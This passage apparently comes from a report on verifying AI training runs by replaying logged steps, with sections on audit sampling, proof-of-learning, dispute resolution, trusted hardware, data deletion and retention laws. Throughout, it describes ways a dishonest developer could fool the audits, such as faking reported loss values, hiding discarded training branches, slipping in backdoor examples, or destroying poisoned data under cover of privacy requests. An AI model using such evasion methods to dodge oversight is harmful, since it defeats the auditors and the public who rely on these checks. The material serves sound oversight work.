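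A low detection rate can still deter a developer that has a lot to lose. Both Shavit and Choi and colleagues assume that the developer will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. A 41% chance of exposure is probably too great a risk for a company that sells its models to the public. An auditor who suspects a deliberate backdoor should not rely on deterrence and may have to replay the whole run.

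### Checking the steps that look unusual

Auditors can try to improve their chances by checking suspicious steps more often. ReplayAudit ranks steps by how unusual their change in loss and the size of their weight update are. The auditor uses about four-fifths of the checks on the top 15% of steps and the rest on steps chosen at random from the remainder.

Xia and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 100 training steps. They calculated how many checks each method would need for a 90% chance of selecting a falsified step, then measured how long audits of that size took.

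| What the developer did | Random checks needed | Guided checks needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupled the learning rate at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Quadrupled the learning rate at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Skipped the update at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

When five steps had a higher learning rate, the ranking put two of them in the top 15%, and when ten did, it put five there. It put none of the skipped updates in the top 15%, so most of the guided checks went to the wrong steps.

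The savings are a best case. The researchers knew which steps were false and used that knowledge to work out how many checks were needed, but a real auditor would not have it. They also measured all the audit times on the same honest run.

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on losses and update sizes reported by the developer. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the falsified steps of a 200-step run with ordinary-looking ones, the guided method needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random selection. An auditor should therefore plan enough random checks first and treat guided checks as an extra.

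In a live trial, the auditor's program drew ten steps from a 100-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model. The first seven passed, and the program rejected the eighth because of the false update size mentioned earlier. By then it had replayed 34 steps. The audit took 145 seconds and the training had taken 363, so auditing a run this short took a large fraction of the time needed to repeat it.

### Checks that allow for rounding

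ReplayAudit can require exact equality because its replays are exact. The 2,100 matching steps mentioned earlier were 900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. Exact replay slows the provider's training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, determinism and record-keeping together made each step take 13 to 50% longer, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this overhead by accepting approximate replays. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it had trained a model, for instance if someone else stole it and claimed to have made it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and has it timestamped or publishes it in a public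 ledger.

The verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. It then measures how far the weights moved between saved copies and replays the intervals with the largest movements in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues chose those intervals because normal training moves the weights in small steps, so a large jump may mean that someone joined two unrelated training histories. The verifier accepts an interval if its replay ends close enough to the saved weights.

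Srivastava and colleagues note that later analyses found a dishonest developer can forge records that pass tolerance-based checks. Exact comparison allows no tolerance, which is a strong argument for bitwise determinism in any audit where the developer might cheat.

Choi and colleagues set out to close some of these gaps without requiring exact replay. They call the goal proof-of-training-data: convincing an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. In their scheme, the developer has to compute the random seed from the data:

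seed = hash(hash of example 1, hash of example 2, …, a random number)

The seed depends on the training data and determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which gives completely different starting weights and a different order. A developer that already has a trained model therefore can't change the dataset and still present a consistent history.

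They also found a cheap test of whether a checkpoint really came from the data listed for it. A language model briefly does better on text it has just seen:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example

In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this measure of memorization was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the example, and then slowly declined. If the developer had joined two different runs, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join. If the developer had skipped part of the listed data, there was no sign that the model had memorized that part. Testing 1% of the data was enough, and this and the seed check together took 1.3% as much computation as the training. The effect was stronger in larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

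An auditor can use a memorization test to screen every segment of training and replay only the suspicious ones. But the test can't reveal secret additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual, but replaying the segment revealed the difference. They acknowledge that a small addition, such as the examples needed for a backdoor, could escape all their checks.

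The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the data don't exist when training starts. Developers can instead commit to the rollouts one batch at a time, by hashing each batch as they use it and adding the hash to the chain of commitments. The auditor still needs a separate check that the model produced the text, such as recomputing the logged probabilities.

### Finding the step in dispute

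When a replay doesn't match the record, the auditor and developer need to find the first step where the replay diverged. If the developer hashed every step, the auditor can compare those hashes with the replay's. Otherwise, they can search for the step by repeatedly halving the range of steps it could be in.

Srivastava and colleagues describe such a procedure for an auditor who has repeated the whole training run. Both sides arrange the hashes of their saved states in a hash tree and compare the top hashes. If these differ, the two sides move down the tree, each time into the half that contains the first disagreement. This takes about eight rounds for 200 saved states and about 18 for 224,000. The search ends at two neighboring states, where both sides agree on the first but not the second. A developer that refuses to answer within a set time fails the audit.

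*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute down further. It is designed for a client who pays two or more companies to run the same training and receives different results. Because hashes are small, each company sends a batch of checkpoint hashes at once instead of halving. The companies then retrain only the segment where they first disagree, save more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat the comparison until they reach a single step. A company has to recompute less than 6% of the run with 20 checkpoints in each round, and about 1% with 100.

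The companies then compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. They find an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where they agree on the inputs but not on the output, and a referee recomputes only that operation. This takes roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model, so the referee can be the client or a court's technical expert.

Verde's referee identifies the correct result if at least one of the companies is honest, but will accept a false result if they all cheat. Honest companies must also get identical bits, even on different hardware. In 2025, Verde's library for this worked only on single GPUs with 32-bit numbers. Gensyn, the company that developed Verde, later extended the library to the cluster that trained Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues invite volunteers to check individual steps of that training run.

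A large AI developer is unlikely to pay another company to repeat its training, but an auditor can fill that role by replaying one interval. The procedure then protects both sides, because neither the auditor's claim that a replay failed nor the developer's denial has to be taken on trust. It shows whose arithmetic was wrong but not why, since silent data corruption can cause the same mismatch as a false record.

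### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay from step 100 to step 200 doesn't check the state at step 100. If a model was trained from scratch, the auditor can regenerate the starting weights from the seed, but has to replay every interval to link them to the final model. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that model and another for any model it was based on. Jin and colleagues instead assume that the provider has honestly published a hash of the base model. If the base model contained a backdoor, the finished model could still contain it even if every step of the fine-tuning matched the record.

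A match doesn't show that the declared data were harmless. But the commitment gives auditors a fixed dataset to search, and the developer can't remove anything from it without causing a mismatch.

Discarded branches are harder to detect. Suppose a developer copies a checkpoint, trains ten versions with slightly different settings, and releases the one that scores best on a safety test. The released version's record will replay perfectly, but the auditor won't know that nine others existed or that selection may partly explain the good score. Proof-of-training-data also permits this, because it lets the developer run several experiments by choosing a random number that is included in the seed. The auditor could require a commitment at the start of every run and branch, but a developer that wanted to hide a run or branch would not submit a commitment for it.

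To find undeclared runs, an auditor has to monitor the hardware as well as the records. In 2023, Shavit proposed that each AI chip save a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would later read the hashes from randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to the weights behind each hash. If it couldn't, it might have used the chip for an undeclared run. Governments would also track who owns the chips, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

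Inspectors would have to check only a small share of the chips. Shavit gives the example of an owner with 100,000 H100 chips, each of which saves a hash about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year if the run used about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They would have to check only 60 if the run were 13 times larger, because a larger run leaves hashes on more chips.

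Shavit's system is still only a design. It needs secure chip software that owners cannot switch off, and inspectors who can recognize physical tampering. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI training is also hard to distinguish from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Until a system like this exists, a developer can prove that it carried out a declared run but has no comparable way to prove that it carried out no others.

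The auditor also has to check that the model in the record is the one the public uses. ReplayAudit's seal includes a hash of the final weights, but the developer could serve a different model or modify the weights after sealing. The auditor would need to periodically hash the weights on the servers that answer users' requests and compare the result with the sealed hash.

### Replaying without taking away weights or data

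In ReplayAudit, the auditor receives the full states and batches for the steps it checks. This is acceptable when a client audits a company that trained a model on the client's own data. But a leading AI developer would be very unlikely to let an outside auditor take its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

The developer can limit what it reveals by opening only the parts of the record that the auditor selects, as Jia and colleagues suggest for private datasets. If training goes through the data once and the auditor checks 5% of the steps, the auditor sees 5% of the data. But even one full-state checkpoint contains a complete copy of the model.

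Shavit proposes a neutral computing cluster that the auditor and developer both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The auditor first receives only hashes of the weights, data and settings. Later the developer loads the originals onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the selected steps and reports only whether everything matched. The auditor can also use the cluster to run agreed tests, such as searching the training data for forbidden material.

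This would be difficult for the largest models. MAI-Base-1 is reproducible only on a fixed hardware layout, estimated earlier at 8,192 GPUs, and a neutral cluster of that size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun a selected segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals, and repeat this within smaller segments until what remains is small enough for the auditor to check. The auditor must do that final check independently, because a machine under the developer's control could return the expected hash without computing anything.

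AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, recomputes selected parts of a run on the company's premises inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. The owner of the machine can't read or change what happens inside, and the processor can prove to an outsider which program is running there. The auditor's program can therefore use the secret weights and send out only the result of the check.

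These protected areas are too small and slow to train a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. During normal training, the company stores and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks, as well as the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block. After the company hands over the hashes, the client chooses some blocks and the protected program recomputes them.

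For an 8-billion-parameter model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, fine-tuning took 21% longer, and checking a block took 48 seconds. The stored values took up 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, or about 71 megabytes each. That is manageable for fine-tuning, but pretraining would require many petabytes.

AFTUNE allows a small tolerance when comparing recomputed blocks, because the protected processor rounds differently from the GPUs used for training. Jin and colleagues found that, in the attacks they tried, harmful changes to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than these rounding errors. Earlier tolerance-based schemes were weak, however, which is still a reason for caution.

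AFTUNE needs bitwise-exact replay when the company saves storage by keeping checkpoints for only some of the blocks. If the state at the start of a selected block is missing, the company rebuilds it by rerunning the earlier steps on its ordinary hardware. The protected program accepts the rebuilt state only if its hash matches the commitment. For layers that cannot run deterministically, the company keeps every checkpoint. An auditor could use the same combination elsewhere. The developer would do the compute-heavy replay on its own cluster, the hash would show that it reached the right state, and protected hardware would independently check a small part of the computation.

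Some newer GPUs, including the H100, also have protected modes, which could allow much larger checks. Srivastava and colleagues point out that these modes slow down the computation and that extracting the secret key from a single GPU would destroy the guarantee. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid trusted hardware by proving mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original program. For a model with 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

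Evaluators who work inside the company, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes, could avoid many of these problems because the weights and data would never leave the company. But a replay audit would require more than permission to interview staff, read internal documents and test the finished model. The evaluators would need to receive the commitments during training, choose which steps to replay after the run is sealed, and inspect the code and batches for those steps. They would also need to install and control the software on the machines that run the replay, and be free to report a mismatch even if the company disagrees about its cause.

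## Which checkpoints and data must still be kept, and what do current rules require?

A developer that relies on replay still has to keep full-state checkpoints from certain points in the run, the exact training data, and everything needed to run the old software. The law requires much less, since retention rules for AI developers mostly cover documents about a model. Privacy law can also require a developer to delete data that a replay needs.

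### Where to keep full-state checkpoints

The cost-minimizing interval calculated earlier treats all steps alike, but some points in a run deserve a checkpoint wherever they fall.

The starting weights are among the checkpoints to keep. A seed can regenerate them only as long as the old program still produces the same random numbers, so storing a copy is a sensible precaution. If a fine-tuning run starts from another company's model, the developer should keep its own copy in case that company withdraws it.

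The developer should also save a checkpoint wherever the data mix or training phase changes. A replay of Open-1B can run straight through the batch size increases at about steps 1,272 and 76,718, because the same program handled all the batch sizes. But in a larger run, a new phase may bring longer texts, different kernels or a different division of work among the GPUs. A checkpoint exactly at the boundary means each replay needs only one setup. Auditors are also likely to examine these boundaries, since a new data mix is an obvious possible cause when a model's behavior changes.

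The developer should keep two checkpoints for each manual intervention, one just before and one just after. An auditor can replay the run from the earlier checkpoint without the intervention and compare the results. The later one is needed if the log is incomplete. For example, if an engineer edited some weights with a script that nobody kept, a replay cannot reproduce the edit but can resume from the later checkpoint. If the engineer went back to an older checkpoint, the developer should also keep the last state of the abandoned branch, because replaying the released model's record won't recover it.

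In reinforcement learning, the developer should keep the training state from the start, the end, and each point where the tasks or scoring change. Checkpoints in between should be closer together than the cost formula suggests, because each replay also depends on the rollout log, and an exact replay can't continue past a gap in that log.

Some computations can't be made deterministic. If only a single step is nondeterministic, a checkpoint right after it is enough. If a whole phase is, the developer has to store every state from that phase that an auditor might want to recover exactly.

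These extra checkpoints are affordable. For MAI-Base-1, keeping one for five years costs about $13,800 at the prices assumed earlier. Keeping twenty would cost $276,000, which adds 12% to the $2.3 million already estimated for storage and ten replays.

### Weights-only snapshots as a safeguard

If replay fails, for example because the data or the GPUs are gone, an auditor can still load a weights-only snapshot and test the model. For MAI-Base-1, keeping a 16-bit snapshot for five years costs about $2,300, a sixth as much as a full-state checkpoint.

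Snapshots are most useful at the steps an auditor is most likely to ask about, such as those where the loss or a test score jumped, or those that produced a version the developer used internally or gave to outside testers. The developer should also keep the weights of any intermediate version whose test results it relied on in a safety decision, because nobody can recheck those results without them.

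Snapshots also make approximate replay more informative. Suppose a developer has full-state checkpoints at steps 100 and 200 and a snapshot at step 150. An auditor who wants the weights from step 137 can compare the replayed weights with the originals at step 150, 13 steps later, instead of at step 200.

### How a run stops being replayable

Training data is probably the easiest part of the record to lose. A person may ask the developer to delete their data, a licence may expire, or a copyright dispute may end with an agreement to destroy copies. If the developer stored only a list of web addresses, some pages will have changed or disappeared.

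Losing even a tiny fraction of the training data can prevent bitwise replay. Open-1B's documents average 1,356 tokens, so a batch in the main phase contains about 3,500 documents and a 100-step interval about 350,000. If the developer lost one document in ten thousand at random, each interval would be missing about 35, and almost none could be replayed to the end. If it lost one in a million, about 70% of the intervals would still be complete.

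If a document is missing, training cannot be replayed exactly between the step that used it and the next full-state checkpoint. The developer should replace a deleted document with a placeholder of the same length, because Open-1B's program joins documents end to end and every later window would otherwise shift. The placeholder keeps the later batches correct and allows an approximate replay.

Sometimes the developer still has the data but can't share it. Hatta notes that many training datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, and that developers collected some of them under legal exceptions that allow text mining but not redistribution. An auditor may then have to run the replay on the developer's premises.

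The developer can also lose hardware and software. It may sell its last GPUs of the right type, or find that the archived software image lacks a driver. Small files are easy to overlook, such as the key to an encrypted archive, or the file that links the code numbers in a training log to the text of the examples. The archive and the log are useless without them.

### Replaying a run with data removed

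Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to erase personal data "without undue delay" under certain conditions. A replay archive can conflict with this requirement because it keeps everything the model was trained on. The regulation makes an exception for data that an organization has a legal duty to process, but a developer that keeps data for replay voluntarily would find it hard to rely on it.

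Replay can also help a developer comply. The researcher Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, proposes replaying training without the deleted examples, so that they no longer influence the model. This is a form of machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. It works as follows:

1. The developer loads a full-state checkpoint from before the model first saw the data.
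2. It replays the later steps in their original order, with the same random seeds and learning rates, but leaves out the deleted examples.
3. If a step has no examples left, it skips the update and does not advance the optimizer's step counter.

The log stores a 32-byte record for each small batch, so a log of 800,000 small batches takes up about 26 megabytes. Each record contains a hash of the example IDs in order, the random seed, the learning rate, the optimizer's step number, the length of the batch, a flag for the last small batch in a step, and a checksum. A separate file with restricted access links each hash to the IDs. X recommends computing the hashes with a secret key when the data are sensitive.

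The method requires the program to add up the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because removing an example from an average changes the weight of the others. Suppose three examples have gradients of 2, 4 and 6, and the developer removes the third. The sum falls from 12 to 6, and the other two contribute what they did before. The average falls from 4 to 3, and each remaining example now counts for a half instead of a third. Dividing the sum by the original number of examples would also keep the weights the same.

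X first tested the method on a tiny language model. When replay started from a checkpoint saved after the model had seen some of the unwanted data, the resulting weights differed by up to 0.029 from those of a model trained without that data. In a run of six steps that started from an earlier checkpoint, the weights and optimizer state matched exactly.

A later version of the paper reports larger single-GPU tests, using Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion. X removed the chosen examples from the stored data, replayed the training, and compared the result with a separate run in which those examples had no effect on the loss. The weights and optimizer states were bit-identical, even when X removed a random 5% of the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training data. These runs continued training existing models. X has not demonstrated the method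 on several GPUs or for a series of deletion requests.

The replayed model also differs from one trained from scratch on the smaller dataset. The replay leaves gaps where the deleted examples were, while a new run would fill those positions with other text and end at different weights.

Cost is the main obstacle for a large model. The replay has to start before the first deleted example and continue to the end of training. If k examples are scattered at random through the run, the average share to replay is:

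share of the run = k ÷ (k + 1)

Removing one example means rerunning half of pretraining on average, and removing nine scattered examples means rerunning 90%. For MAI-Base-1, removing nine would cost about $17 million in pretraining compute alone, so a developer would have to collect many requests and process them together. The developer would also have to repeat the later training, where the logged rollouts are a particular problem because the old model generated them and may have reproduced the deleted text.

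After unlearning, an auditor can replay the new model's training history, but can replay the original run only up to the first deleted example. The old checkpoints are still influenced by the deleted data and may contain memorized parts of it. X's experiments show that the deleted examples were gone from the data used for replay, but not from backups or old checkpoints, and X does not claim that the method satisfies Article 17. A developer should get legal advice on whether it may keep the old checkpoints before promising them to an auditor.

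The developer should log every deletion, with the date, the reason, the affected steps and the hash of the deleted example. If the original commitment was a hash tree, the auditor can still verify the rest of the batch. A dishonest developer could use a privacy request as an excuse to destroy poisoned examples, so someone independent should inspect the data before it is deleted, or at least confirm that the request is genuine.

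### Testing replay before it is needed

A developer should test each checkpoint soon after saving it, while the original run is still producing states for comparison. The test restarts training from the stored copy, runs perhaps 20 steps and compares the hashes of the resulting states with those from the original run. This would reveal a missing optimizer state, a wrong schedule position or a kernel that gives varying results.

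X's software won't process deletion requests until it has passed a similar test. It trains for 100 steps twice and compares every byte, then replays 100 steps from a checkpoint and compares the result with the direct run. It also scans the log for gaps, and it won't replay if the hardware or any software version has changed.

For MAI-Base-1, replaying 20 steps would cost about $1,700, and ten minutes of preparation on 8,192 GPUs would add $6,800. Testing all of the roughly 83 checkpoints would cost about $700,000, and each test would need a second cluster or a pause in training. It would be cheaper to test one or two checkpoints in each phase and rely on ordinary restarts to test the others. Whenever a failure forces the run to repeat steps, the developer can compare the new hashes with the old ones, as Donaghy and colleagues did each time they restarted Open-1B.

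A short test doesn't check the data needed later in the interval. To check that data, the developer can rebuild every batch from the archive once a year and compare its hash with the one in the log. For MAI-Base-1, this means reading 120 terabytes, but it requires no GPUs.

The most important test is to replay one complete interval between checkpoints from each training phase, using only archived files, before the developer retires the hardware. For MAI-Base-1, replaying each interval would cost about $227,000 if checkpoints were 2,700 steps apart. An auditor should choose the intervals so that the developer can't prepare only the ones it knows will work.

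The developer can then run the same intervals on the replacement GPUs. If the results differ, it can measure the reproduction error at every step while the exact weights are still available, so later auditors would know roughly how far to trust an approximate replay on the new machines. This is also the last good chance to regenerate the states auditors are likely to want and store them as snapshots.

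### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of how they trained the model and on what data. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission began enforcement on August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

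Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers fill in a standard form or record the same information another way. They keep earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect them from unintended changes. Regulators can request additional information they need for their work, but this doesn't oblige a developer to have kept every checkpoint from the run.

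The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires developers of the most advanced models to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in larger systems, its safety tests and its safeguards for at least ten years. They must keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, and this could arguably include an intermediate checkpoint examined during an investigation. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from a model's tests, not from its training.

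California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full information for five years.

New York's legislature passed a broader retention duty in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. That version would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, so the amended text sets the current duty.

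| Rule | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency | Model documentation, including old versions | 10 years after release |
| EU Code, safety and security | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | At least 10 years after release |
| EU Code, serious incidents | Information gathered about the incident | At least 5 years |
| California, SB 53 | Full information behind redacted documents | 5 years |
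| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol and test records | Time in use plus 5 years |

None of these retention duties mentions replay, and none expressly requires a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints or training logs. A developer could delete every intermediate checkpoint soon after release and still follow the EU's documentation measures for ten years. An auditor who wants to replay a run therefore needs a separate agreement with the developer, preferably signed before training starts.

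Ten years would be a reasonable period for such an agreement, since the EU documents must be kept that long anyway. Keeping MAI-Base-1's roughly 83 checkpoints for ten years would cost about $2.3 million in ordinary storage, or about $115,000 in archival storage at a twentieth of the price. Once exact replay is no longer possible, the developer could reduce most checkpoints to weights-only snapshots and keep the full state only at phase changes and other important points, where an auditor might still want to start an approximate replay.

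### What open projects publish

Some open projects publish far more than these rules require. Donaghy and colleagues list Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as projects that release their training data and recipes along with the weights. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each of its original models, closely spaced at the start and then every 1,000 steps. Ai2 labels its Olmo checkpoints by training stage, step and number of tokens. For example, one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint comes from step 1,907,359 of the first stage, after about 4 trillion tokens. Anyone who wants to replay training from a published checkpoint should first check that it includes the optimizer state, which may be missing because many users need only the weights.

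Standards for open AI differ on how much a project should publish. According to Hatta, the highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. The Open Source Initiative's definition, from October 2024, requires the code and the weights, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A project can meet either standard without making its training bitwise reproducible.

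Open-1B goes further, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step and the complete dataset. The data comes from four public collections, and Donaghy and colleagues kept only permissively licensed files from the code collection. Publishing the data makes it much harder to lose, because other people can keep copies. It also makes deletion harder, because if someone later asks Gensyn to remove a document, the company can delete only its own copy, not those that others have downloaded.
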